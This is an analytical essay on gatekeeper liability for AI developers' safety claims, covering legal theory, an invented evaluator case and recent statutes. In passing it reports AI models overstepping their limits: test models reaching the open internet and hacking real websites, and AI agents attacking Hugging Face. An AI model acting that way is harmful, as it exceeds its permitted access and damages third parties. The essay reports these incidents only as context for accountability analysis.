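# Gatekeeper Liability and Truthful Safety Disclosures by AI Developers

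## Safety claims by AI developers and the people who vouch for them

Gatekeeper liability is a legal penalty, or a duty to pay damages, for someone who could have stopped another party's misconduct by refusing approval but did not. The standard example is an accountant who signs a company's false accounts. The managers invented the numbers, but investors bought shares partly because the accountant had signed them off.

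Companies that build AI models now publish claims about how dangerous those models are. Directors approve the claims, auditors and outside evaluators check some of them, and lawyers read the drafts. The argument for making these people pay when a claim proves false rests on the prediction that they will then check claims more carefully before release, making the claims more accurate. The claims at issue, called safety representations, are statements by an AI developer, or by someone vouching for it, about a model's risks, its testing or the developer's safety practices.

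### What developers publish, and why it may flatter the model

A developer sets out its standing promises in its frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which has been in force since July 8, has chapters on risk reports, redactions, external review and governance. Developers also publish a system card with each model, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models at once and give an overall verdict. Developers make safety claims in their marketing too. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes Anthropic promoting its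 safeguards in the run-up to a sale of shares to the public.

AI developers have several motives to overstate the safety of their products. Business customers want a product that won't embarrass them, investors want one that courts and regulators will leave alone, and legislators feel less need to act when the industry looks careful. Developers' own safety frameworks add a less obvious motive. If a developer finds that its model exceeds a danger threshold, its own policy requires extra safeguards, which cost money and can delay a release. The people making that decision therefore have a reason to find that the model falls just below the threshold.

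Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic concedes that its models may significantly help such actors, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading developers to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even when it is technically under. That is somewhat reassuring about how developers will act, but less so for a reader who takes "below the threshold" literally.

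Overstatement matters more because outsiders mostly can't catch it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalizes, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Even members of Congress have trouble getting this kind of information. Rep. Casar's office had to ask Anthropic a second time whether anyone had noticed odd activity in certain test environments before July 23, because the company's first reply had not addressed the question.

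Developers do not always know whether their own safety claims are true. By thezvi's account, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during testing, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at its rival OpenAI. A developer can therefore make a false safety claim without lying, so how the law treats honest mistakes matters a great deal.

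(Anthropic supplies most of the known errors because it discloses the most. The Next Web found nothing comparable from any rival about its own safeguards. This is not evidence that Anthropic makes more mistakes.)

### Four types of safety representation

The simplest type of claim is a factual statement about testing, such as "we ran test X and the model scored Y." In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that was not yet in place for the runs whose scores it published. Nothing suggests dishonesty. Showing that such a statement is false takes little expert judgment, but a critic needs the run logs and the grading code, which are on the developer's servers.

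A developer's claim that it followed the framework or another safety policy is harder to test. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after AI agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. The state attorney general's office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to comply with its own internal policies. Proving these allegations requires comparing each promise with records of what staff did, and the attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. A promise to run a named test before every release is also easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

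Opinions and forecasts about risk are the hardest safety claims to prove false. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as "very low." Reviewers from the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk is high. Critics often cannot show more than inadequate support, because a year without disaster does not confirm a "very low" forecast, and a disaster could be bad luck. A critic can show that the speaker did not believe the opinion, that a fact underlying it was false, or that the evidence was too thin for the confidence expressed.

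The last type is the misleading omission, where each sentence may be true but the overall impression is false. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's own account, reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published during this period, did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched for misuse and found none that was clearly concerning, but it revised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low."

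To prove that an omission was misleading, a critic must identify the missing fact and show that it would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion. Anthropic's own revision is good evidence that it would have. Whether anyone at Anthropic knew of the omission in February is a separate question that would decide the case under some legal standards.

### The people who vouch

Scholars of financial markets describe gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The auditor is the standard example. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that there is no settled list, and some scholars object to counting a company's own directors. For AI safety claims, four groups matter.

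| Gatekeeper | What it sees | What it can refuse | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | What management brings to the board, plus whatever they insist on seeing | Approval of a release, a framework change or a risk report | The developer |
| Auditors | The records and procedures their contract covers | A certificate or a clean opinion | Usually the developer |
| Evaluators | The model, plus whatever private evidence the developer shares | Agreement with the risk assessment; use of their name | The developer or donors |
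| Counsel | Drafts, internal messages and legal advice, under a duty of confidentiality | Sign-off, a legal opinion, further work for the client | The developer |

Directors have the most formal power. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's framework, lists the commitments that seem to matter most. Under one of them, big capability advances can be vetoed by the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. The Trust can also demand an external review of the risk reports, but had not done so as of August 2026.

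An auditor compares a company's records and procedures with a written standard and signs a conclusion, while an evaluator tests the model or critiques the developer's reasoning about risk. Big accounting firms have begun to sell AI audits, and accredited auditors can certify a company under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside a firm. Langenbucher lists assigned responsibilities, impact assessments and documented policies among the things it covers. A company could do all of this well and still be wrong about whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

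Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify developers' safety claims using deep access to private information. They rank such audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Anyone who vouches for a developer today therefore has to trust it to some extent.

How much an evaluator sees depends on the developer. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is a lot by the industry's standards, but all of it came through Anthropic. An evaluator usually cannot stop a release, and its leverage is that developers value its endorsement. In the September system card, for example,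 Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but cited METR's testing as "consistent with" Anthropic's own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research.

Lawyers may see more candid material than anyone else, but they are the least free to talk about it. A lawyer can block a statement by refusing to clear it, though the public will probably never hear why.

Nearly everyone in the table takes money from the company whose claims they check. The usual worry is capture, where a gatekeeper gradually comes to serve the party it is supposed to check.

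### One invented case, four legal standards

Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model, Larkfield-3. Larkfield writes in the system card that the model is below its danger threshold for help with biological weapons, and that Oster Labs, an independent evaluator, tested the model and agreed. Larkfield's board has approved the card and counsel has cleared the wording. Larkfield does not mention there that Oster had two days to test the model, could use only the version with safeguards on, and saw none of the in-house results. Oster had described these limits in a private memo to Larkfield, then approved the sentence that named it. Six months later, a government laboratory tests the model without safeguards and finds that it is above the threshold.

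The partial access is a serious flaw. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on dangerous tasks even if it can do them. Anthropic found several of its own biology tests prone to this problem, and took several scores from an earlier version of the model without that training. Oster had no such version, so it may have measured the model's refusals more than its ability.

*Strict liability* is liability for a false statement or harm, however careful the defendant was. Larkfield is liable because "below the threshold" was false. Whether Oster is liable depends on which statement a court attributes to it. It is true that Oster agreed, but if agreeing counts as vouching for the threshold claim itself, Oster is liable too, and would have been even after a flawless three-month test. Langenbucher notes that strict liability appeals to courts because they need not work out what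 reasonable care would have been.

*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or professional would take. Oster will probably argue that two days of testing is normal in its trade, but in the United States that is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court applying the same reasoning to Oster would weigh the burden of two more weeks of testing against the harm from a wrong answer about biological weapons. Larkfield is in a worse position because it had Oster's memo and left out the limits.

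*Scienter* is knowledge that a statement is false, an intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness about its truth. If both companies sincerely believed the model was below the threshold, both would probably escape liability for that sentence. The sentence about Oster is more dangerous for Larkfield, whose staff knew about the two days and could guess what readers would assume. Against Oster, one internal message reading "we can't say this on two days' work" might be enough to prove scienter. Scienter is harder to prove against a gatekeeper who never looks, because that gatekeeper knows very little, though the recklessness rule partly addresses this problem.

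A *due-diligence defense* protects a defendant from liability if it shows that it investigated reasonably and believed the statement. The level of care required may be much the same as under negligence, but the defendant has to prove it took that care, rather than the plaintiff having to prove it didn't. This matters when the two companies hold the memo, the access terms and the board minutes. A Larkfield director who asked how much access Oster had, got a false answer and reasonably believed it would have a decent defense, while a director who read only the finished card would struggle to show a reasonable investigation.

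### False statements and harm

Larkfield could owe money for its false system card even if nobody misuses the model. Customers who paid for a safer product than they got have already lost something, and some newer statutes ban false safety statements outright. Larkfield could also owe money to the victims of an attack that its model made possible, even if the card was entirely accurate.

The California Attorney General's Office has brought a case against OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, with both a deception claim and a nuisance claim. The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about control and oversight. If the allegations are right, those assurances were misleading before any agent reached Hugging Face. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, including an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and would make sense even if OpenAI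 had said nothing about safety.

For gatekeepers, the false statement is the more natural basis for liability, because they vouched for the developer's claims. Oster did not build Larkfield-3, so a victim seeking damages from Oster for an attack would normally also have to show that a truthful card would have changed something, for example that Larkfield would have held the model back. Refunds and civil penalties have some relation to what a company earned, whereas the damage from a biological attack could be many times what an evaluator owns. Oster would quickly become what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it would not have enough assets or insurance to pay the damages, and the threat of a larger award would then give it no further reason to be careful.

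## The theory of gatekeeper liability

Larkfield wrote the false system card and has far more money than Oster Labs, so the obvious policy is to penalize Larkfield and leave Oster alone. Legal theory about gatekeepers mostly starts from that presumption and asks when to depart from it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the law can realistically impose on the wrongdoer will deter it.
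2. Gatekeepers do not already have enough private reason to refuse, such as concern for their reputation.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could hire.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

In finance, penalties on the wrongdoer often fail because a company that falsified its accounts is bankrupt by the time anyone sues. Bankruptcy is less of a concern with false safety claims, since a large AI developer can usually afford a fine. The better reason to involve gatekeepers in AI is that outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a safety claim. If only one false claim in 20 is discovered, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain to deter lying, and courts tend to be reluctant to impose penalties that large. Oster sees at least some of the evidence before publication.

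AI fits the third condition least well. A listed company needs audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign causes it real trouble. If Oster refuses, however, Larkfield can delete one sentence from the system card and publish the rest, or look for a more lenient evaluator. The fourth condition is also doubtful for now, given that Brundage and colleagues think audits deep enough to rule out deception are not yet feasible. Liability alone would not require an outside review or give reviewers access, but a law that did both might reduce these problems.

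### Reputation, and when it is worth selling

Kraakman's second condition has been the most disputed. A gatekeeper with a valuable enough reputation will refuse to sign false statements even without legal liability.

*The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (Gilson and Kraakman, 1984) gave the standard account of how gatekeepers work in finance. Investors can't easily check what a company tells them, and a company raising money once has little reputation to lose. An investment bank returns to the same investors repeatedly, so it can in effect rent its reputation to the company. Investors believe the bank because it would lose future business if they caught it vouching for a fraud.

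In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, investors in Continental Illinois Bank sued its auditor for fraud. Judge Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court, reasoned that two years of audit fees were far less than the firm would lose if people thought it covered up for clients (Easterbrook, 1990). He added that joining in the fraud would have been irrational for the firm's partners, who would bear much of the loss and share none of the profit. The court therefore required specific facts suggesting that the auditor knew of the fraud, and it threw out the lawsuit because the investors had not supplied them.

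Easterbrook's reasoning depends on the amounts. A gatekeeper that cares only about money will sign a statement it knows to be false when

**G > p(R + L)**

where G is its gain from signing, p is the chance of exposure, R is the reputational loss if exposed, and L is the damages it can actually pay.

Suppose Oster would earn $2 million by signing and lose $10 million of future business if exposed. A court might award $100 million against it, but Oster has only $5 million, so L is $5 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, Oster's expected loss is 10% of $15 million, or $1.5 million, and it signs. At 20% the expected loss is $3 million, and it refuses. The break-even point is about 13%. Without any liability it would be 20%, so liability deters Oster when the chance of exposure is between about 13% and 20%. The deterrent would be much stronger if Oster could pay the whole award, because the break-even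 point would then be just under 2%.

Even the $5 million may be optimistic, because L matters only if somebody sues and wins. A company's managers rarely sue the gatekeeper that helped them. Eckstein and Shapira found in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) that outside firms that check companies' legal compliance are seldom held accountable for their failures. One obstacle is the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, under which a court may refuse to help one wrongdoer recover from another. If the managers' fraud counts as the company's own, the company may lose its claim against the firm that should have caught the fraud.

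John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, became the best-known critic of relying on reputation, particularly after the collapse of the energy company Enron. His explanations, several of which Langenbucher summarizes, match the terms of the formula fairly well. Audit firms had begun selling consulting to the companies they audited, which raised G. Investors often can't tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed, so p is low. In a stock-market boom, investors stop caring who vouched for what, which lowers R. Coffee also described a decline in the threat of litigation before the scandals, which lowered L.

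Coffee also points out that a firm's statements are signed by individuals, whose incentives can differ from the firm's. For example, an audit partner might get a $300,000 bonus for keeping a large client happy by signing a false statement. If the falsehood is exposed, the firm loses $15 million, of which the partner bears 2%, also $300,000. The partner therefore expects to gain by signing unless exposure is certain, even though the firm as a whole would want to refuse. The firm can partly fix this through internal review and by clawing back pay. Liability gives the firm a reason to do so, but the partner's incentives change only if the firm acts.

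In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy put the theoretical objection more bluntly. If companies would sacrifice their reputations when doing so was profitable, as scholars assumed, gatekeepers might too. A gatekeeper's reputation is worth the present value of the future fees it brings in. Losing $2 million a year for ten years is equivalent to losing about $15 million today at a 5% interest rate, but only about $10 million at 15%. A gatekeeper that is short of cash or about to leave the business has less to lose. Gilson and Kraakman had themselves accepted that the gains from cheating can exceed the cost of a lost reputation.

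Partnoy draws some of his evidence from tax shelters. A former chair of the American Bar Association's tax section estimated a one-in-50 chance that the tax authorities would successfully penalize a single doubtful transaction in a very large company's return. Clients were offering tax lawyers up to $1 million for an opinion that such a deal was legitimate. If a lawyer's own chance of exposure was also one in 50, a $1 million fee would exceed the expected loss unless exposure would cost the lawyer at least $50 million. "They are buying your good name," another tax lawyer said of the clients. Partnoy concedes that endorsing a tax shelter differs from auditing accounts, and that much of the evidence about gatekeepers' culture is anecdotal. The example does show that some respected professionals made this calculation and that it favored signing.

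Legal rules can also weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. When the law requires a signature from a certain kind of firm, those firms have customers whether or not anyone trusts them. Partnoy calls this a "regulatory license." Making outside review compulsory could help meet Kraakman's third condition by giving evaluators the power to block a release, but it would also guarantee them business.

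### Lying and failing to check

The formula describes a gatekeeper who knows that the statement is false. Many false safety claims are honest mistakes, so for AI the gatekeeper's more important decision may be how thoroughly to check claims.

Suppose one in ten of the claims that reach Oster is false and Oster doesn't know which. An extra round of testing would cost Oster $200,000 per claim and catch half of the false ones. Clients correct the errors Oster finds, so Oster keeps its fee either way. At a 20% chance of exposure, each false claim that gets through costs Oster $3 million on average. Extra testing would catch one false claim for every 20 claims tested, saving Oster an average of $150,000 per claim. That is less than the testing costs, so Oster doesn't do it. If Oster had to pay $15 million in damages instead of $5 million, the saving would be $250,000 per claim and it would run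 the tests.

The same liability can therefore be enough to deter an outright lie but too small to make a proper investigation worthwhile. If plaintiffs must prove scienter, Oster owes no damages for an honest mistake, so extra testing saves it only the $100,000 in expected damage to its reputation.

### What the gatekeeper should owe

By the early 2000s, Partnoy and Coffee agreed that reputation was not enough, and both wanted a form of strict liability, but they disagreed about how to limit it.

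In 2001, Partnoy proposed abolishing the due-diligence defense for securities gatekeepers. If a company paid damages for securities fraud, its gatekeepers would automatically pay a share, such as 10% of the cash the company actually paid. Each gatekeeper would choose and publish its percentage in advance, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%, or the amount of its fee. It would be liable only for the part of the disclosure it had worked on, so a law firm would not normally pay for false accounts.

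Strict liability is attractive because nobody has to litigate whether the gatekeeper was careful. Partnoy thought that the due-diligence defense mostly led to expensive formalities. Underwriters, the banks that sell new shares to investors, pay leading law firms for opinions partly so that they can show the opinions to a court later. The Securities and Exchange Commission had issued a rule listing the circumstances relevant to a reasonable investigation, but Partnoy knew of no case in which a court had dismissed a claim because of it. Publishing the percentage of damages a gatekeeper agrees to bear would also be informative, since an auditor willing to bear 15% presumably trusts the accounts more than one who insists on 2%.

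*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes Coffee's version, in which an auditor would act as an insurer of its client's accounts. Its liability would be capped at a multiple, for example ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from that client. Coffee feared that setting liability as a percentage instead would bankrupt audit firms. In his example, a company's market value falls by $50 billion, and 10% of that is $5 billion. He also expected the four remaining big audit firms to settle on the lowest percentage allowed, and managers to prefer an auditor with little at stake because it would be easier to talk into risky accounting.

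The choice of limit makes a large difference to the earlier example. The table keeps Oster's gain at $2 million and its reputational loss at $10 million, treats the $2 million as its annual fee, and assumes for now that it can pay whatever it owes. Each percentage is the chance of exposure at which signing a false statement stops being profitable.

| Rule | Break-even if damages are $100m | Break-even if damages are $1bn |
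|---|---|---|
| No liability | 20% | 20% |
| 5% share of the damages | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 10% share of the damages | 10% | 1.8% |
| Damages up to ten times the fee | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| All of the damages | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Coffee's cap is tougher on gatekeepers in the smaller case, and Partnoy's share is tougher in the larger one. Partnoy's main complaint about the cap is that liability should depend on the harm, and ten times a fee has no connection with it. He adds that a fee-based rule would make gatekeepers liable for the same amount whether a fraud did $100 of harm or $100 million. This criticism seems unfair to Coffee if the multiple is a cap, because a gatekeeper would then owe $100 for a $100 fraud. Partnoy's prediction of endless disputes over what counts as revenue is more convincing.

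On the risk of bankruptcy, Partnoy points out that the damages anyone collects are much smaller than the fall in market value. The average settlement in American securities class actions was $14.7 million in 2001 and $24.3 million in 2002, and the record was $3.5 billion. He compares these averages with ten times the average audit fee, or $13 million, and concludes that the two proposals would cost gatekeepers about the same overall. This comparison seems wrong, because the settlements are what the companies paid, and under his own scheme an auditor would owe only a share. At the legal minimum of five percent, an auditor's share of the 2002 average would be about $1.2 million, slightly less than one year's average audit fee of $1.3 million. Partnoy's rule would then be very mild in an ordinary case and a serious burden mainly in enormous ones.

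In practice, both schemes are limited by how much a gatekeeper can pay. When Ernst & Young, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, faced a large civil suit in 2010, the law professor Lawrence Cunningham guessed that it could survive damages of "probably $1 billion, but not much more," according to a post by Marquette Law School. Oster has $5 million, so every row of the table except the first goes back to 13.3%.

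Insurance could raise the ceiling, but insurance that covers the whole loss at a fixed price also removes the incentive. Indemnities have the same effect. Companies selling shares routinely agree to cover their underwriters' liability, and an evaluator whose client promised to pay its damages would have an L of roughly zero. Any such rule must therefore limit how much of the loss a gatekeeper can pass on, and Partnoy leaves that limit largely to the courts.

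Other scholars never accepted strict liability. Kraakman thought it would deter gatekeepers too much. An auditor does not control its client, and accounting rules leave managers a lot of discretion, so the auditor may be the wrong party to bear the cost of every error. Much earlier, in 1931, Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, warned against exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." A cap on liability addresses the first of these three concerns. Langenbucher rejects extending strict liability to AI gatekeepers.

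A negligence rule avoids punishing careful gatekeepers if courts can tell who was careful. Courts can do that reasonably well for auditors, who have detailed professional standards. They would have much less guidance in deciding how many days of testing a claim about biological weapons requires. Strict liability is more appealing when the standard of care is unclear, but that is also when a careful gatekeeper is most likely to be wrong.

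### When honest clients leave

A gatekeeper that expects to pay damages will raise its fees. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, showed that higher fees can drive away honest clients rather than the dishonest ones who cause the damages. This can happen when gatekeepers can't tell clients apart and so charge everyone for the average risk.

Gatekeeper liability can raise fees enough to drive honest companies away. Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, of which 90 are honest and ten are not, and each review costs it $100,000. Without liability, it charges $100,000. With liability, each dishonest client adds $2 million in expected damages, or $20 million in total. Spread across all 100 clients, this raises the fee by $200,000 to $300,000. If a certificate is worth only $250,000 to an honest company, all 90 leave, and the gatekeeper must charge the remaining ten $2.1 million each to cover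 its costs.

The outcome then depends on how much a certificate is worth to a dishonest company. If it brings in $3 million from deceived customers, all ten dishonest companies stay, and they are the only ones certified. If it brings in $1 million, they leave too, and the market for certificates disappears. If honest companies instead value the certificate at $400,000, no company leaves, and the law makes reviews more expensive without changing who gets one. Hamdani's analysis allows for all three outcomes.

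The example leaves out the main purpose of liability, which is to make gatekeepers look harder. Hamdani includes that effect too. Suppose an extra $50,000 per review lets the gatekeeper catch eight of the ten frauds. The reviews cost $15 million in total, and the two missed frauds cost $4 million. Spread over the 92 companies that pass, that is about $207,000 each, which is low enough that the honest companies stay. Whether liability improves or ruins the market therefore depends largely on whether gatekeepers can tell honest clients from dishonest ones at a tolerable price, which is Kraakman's fourth condition.

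Partnoy replies that gatekeepers can often spot warning signs even when they cannot prove fraud. Ernst & Young received warnings about an accounting scheme at HealthSouth, a hospital company, almost a year before the scheme came to light. Ernst & Young's partners could not confirm it, but they could have charged more or accepted a smaller share of the liability. Coffee's cap would make this harder, because charging a risky client more would also raise the auditor's maximum liability.

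Hamdani's objection seems less serious for the largest AI developers than for companies in general. A handful of them dominate the field, so an evaluator can set a fee for each one based on its own risk instead of charging them all an average. A big developer is also unlikely to give up a useful endorsement because the fee rose by a few hundred thousand dollars. Small developers or the evaluators themselves are more likely to drop out. A nonprofit evaluator with a few million dollars may decide that no fee is worth the risk of vouching for a claim about catastrophe.

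### Several gatekeepers for one statement

Most of this theory assumes a single gatekeeper. In practice, a company's directors, lawyers, auditors and bankers all work on the same disclosure, and how careful each one is depends on what the others do. Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, extends the theory to such cases by comparing gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people whose separate acts cause the same injury.

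If three gatekeepers each catch half of all false claims and work independently, together they miss one in eight. If the second and third rely on the first, they miss half. Relying on another gatekeeper costs less than checking the claims again, and it is often legally safe. American securities law protects an underwriter that reasonably relied on a statement made on an expert's authority, which is one reason underwriters insist on experts with good reputations.

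Tuch is also concerned with the gaps that appear when gatekeepers divide up the work. In the Larkfield case, Oster, counsel and the directors each did something that resembled their job, but nobody had the job of asking whether the sentence about Oster would mislead a reader. Limiting each gatekeeper's liability to its own part of the disclosure, as Partnoy proposed, could make such gaps worse. Making each of them liable for the whole statement would give them all a reason to ask that question, but each would then have to check everything.

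Tuch's preferred reforms would compel gatekeepers to cooperate. For AI, this might mean something as simple as sending Oster's memo to the board. The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels propose having gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that a gatekeeper would satisfy this duty by reporting, without having to block anything, and that existing liability would stay in place. This suits evaluators, who often can't block a release. But a gatekeeper punished for failing to report has a reason to report every trivial doubt, and the regulator's staff would have to read those reports.

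### Liability can make people say less

So far the choice has been between a true statement and a false one. Companies can also say nothing, or avoid finding out.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers over harm, but argues that the prospect of being sued will discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that investigates and finds a danger creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Because society relies on these companies to discover the risks, he calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse," and doubts that any change in the liability rules can fully cure the problem. He proposes regulation in advance, with a government body or neutral experts empowered to make sure that developers investigate properly.

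Ramakrishnan's argument concerns developers' liability for injuries, so it needs some adjustment for gatekeepers and false statements. A developer can avoid liability for false safety claims by making no claims. Suppose publishing the claim "below the threshold" is worth $1 million to Larkfield, and that after careful testing there is still a 10% chance that someone will show it to be false. Under strict liability with damages of $15 million, the expected cost is $1.5 million, so Larkfield stays silent even though the claim is probably true. Under negligence, careful testing should protect Larkfield from liability, so it publishes. Strict liability for voluntary statements therefore discourages honest but uncertain claims as well as lies.

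Gatekeepers can respond to liability in the same way, by saying less. Faced with liability, Oster might demand three months of access before it lets Larkfield use its name. If Larkfield agrees, the law has worked as intended. But Larkfield may prefer to have no outside evaluation, or Oster may agree to a statement so narrow that it can't be wrong, such as "Oster conducted tests on Larkfield-3." The published record would then contain fewer false statements but also less information.

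The legal standard affects how much liability discourages developers from investigating dangers. A scienter standard discourages them most, because ignorance is mostly a defense. Under negligence, failing to test can itself be the breach, so a developer that avoids investigating can still be liable. But it may expect a jury to be more lenient toward a company that missed a danger than toward one whose own staff had written a memo about it.

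### Can a mandatory report be made vague?

Supporters of liability can reply that disclosure should be compulsory. If Larkfield has to publish a safety report and Oster has to sign an opinion on it, neither can escape liability by keeping quiet. But a company can comply with a duty to disclose by saying very little.

A company registering new shares in the United States must publish a lawyer's opinion on whether the shares are legal. Partnoy found that lawyers typically limit this opinion to the minimum the law requires, which is that the shares will be legally issued, fully paid and "non-assessable," meaning that holders can't be asked for more money. The same lawyers usually give the underwriters a private letter saying that, based on their own work on the offering, they believe the prospectus is materially accurate. Lawyers are evidently able to make this statement, which investors would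 want to read, and willing to make it for a client that insists, but the rule doesn't require it in the public opinion.

The rules for an auditor's report at that time were harder to reduce to a formality because they specified more. The auditor had to say whether the audit followed accepted standards, name any procedure it had judged necessary but left out, and explain why. It also had to identify clearly anything in the accounts to which it took exception and, where practicable, state the effect. An auditor could still be wrong or dishonest, and Partnoy complains of a "staggering" number of corrected accounts in the two years before he wrote. But readers and courts could at least tell what the auditor was claiming.

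This suggests that developers can make a mandatory safety report vague much more easily when the law requires a conclusion than when it requires facts. Larkfield could satisfy a duty to "describe any external evaluation" with the misleading sentence it used. If the law required the number of days of access, the model version, the safeguards in place during testing and a list of the in-house results that Oster saw, Larkfield would have to reveal the evaluation's limits or make a false statement that could be checked. Overall verdicts such as "the risk is low" are harder to verify. A rule could require the evidence behind them and any disagreement by the evaluator, but developers would still have latitude in what they call "low".

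Specific questions may become outdated, because whoever drafts them has to know in advance which facts matter, and AI testing changes quickly. A duty to disclose also does not produce information that nobody has collected. If the law requires Larkfield to report the results of every test run without safeguards, and Larkfield has run none, "none" is a complete and truthful answer. To deal with Ramakrishnan's objection, the law would have to require the tests as well as the report, and give someone outside the company the power to decide whether the tests were good enough.

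## Who answers for a false AI safety claim under current laws and bills

California already fines AI developers for some false safety claims. New York will start doing so in January 2027, and a bill in Congress would impose such fines nationally. None of these measures would fine outside reviewers who vouch for a false claim. The federal bill would take away a dishonest reviewer's license, but it would also protect licensed reviewers from most lawsuits after a catastrophe.

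That bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced it on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Much of it concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess AI developers. The table compares the bill with two state laws and with the June draft that preceded it.

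| Measure | Whose false statement it bans | State of mind | Good-faith exception | Maximum penalty | Who may sue for it | What the auditor or IVO risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A developer's, about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or compliance with its framework | None specified | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Nothing |
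| New York RAISE Act | A developer's, in terms close to California's | None specified | Yes, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, model reports | A developer's, in the report it publishes with a model | Knowledge | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state ones | Nothing |
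| FRONTIER Act, replies to an IVO | A very large developer's | None specified | No | $1 million per violation per day | The same | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO reports | An IVO's | Knowledge | No | None | Nobody | Its license |
| June draft, IVO reports | An IVO's | Knowledge | No | None | Nobody | Its license |

### What the states punish

Since January 2026, SB 53 has banned developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how the developers manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as formal reports.

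California's SB 53 exempts a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but careless developer is therefore still liable, and the state does not have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false. This puts the law much closer to negligence than to scienter. The exemption also resembles a due-diligence defense, although SB 53 does not specify which side has to prove reasonableness.

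Larkfield sincerely believed its false claim that the model was below the threshold, so its liability for that claim would depend on how good its in-house testing was. The sentence about Oster is harder to defend, because Larkfield had Oster's memo. SB 53 makes developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it puts no duty on evaluators such as Oster and doesn't require an audit.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million seems too small to deter much by itself. The smallest company it applies to takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours. If only one false claim in 20 is discovered, the expected fine per false claim is at most $50,000. SB 53 also bans frontier developers below the revenue threshold from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

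SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, even if the developer did not lie about it. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the developer writes it into the framework. This improves on a voluntary policy, but it also gives developers a reason to promise "appropriate" safeguards instead of a specific test.

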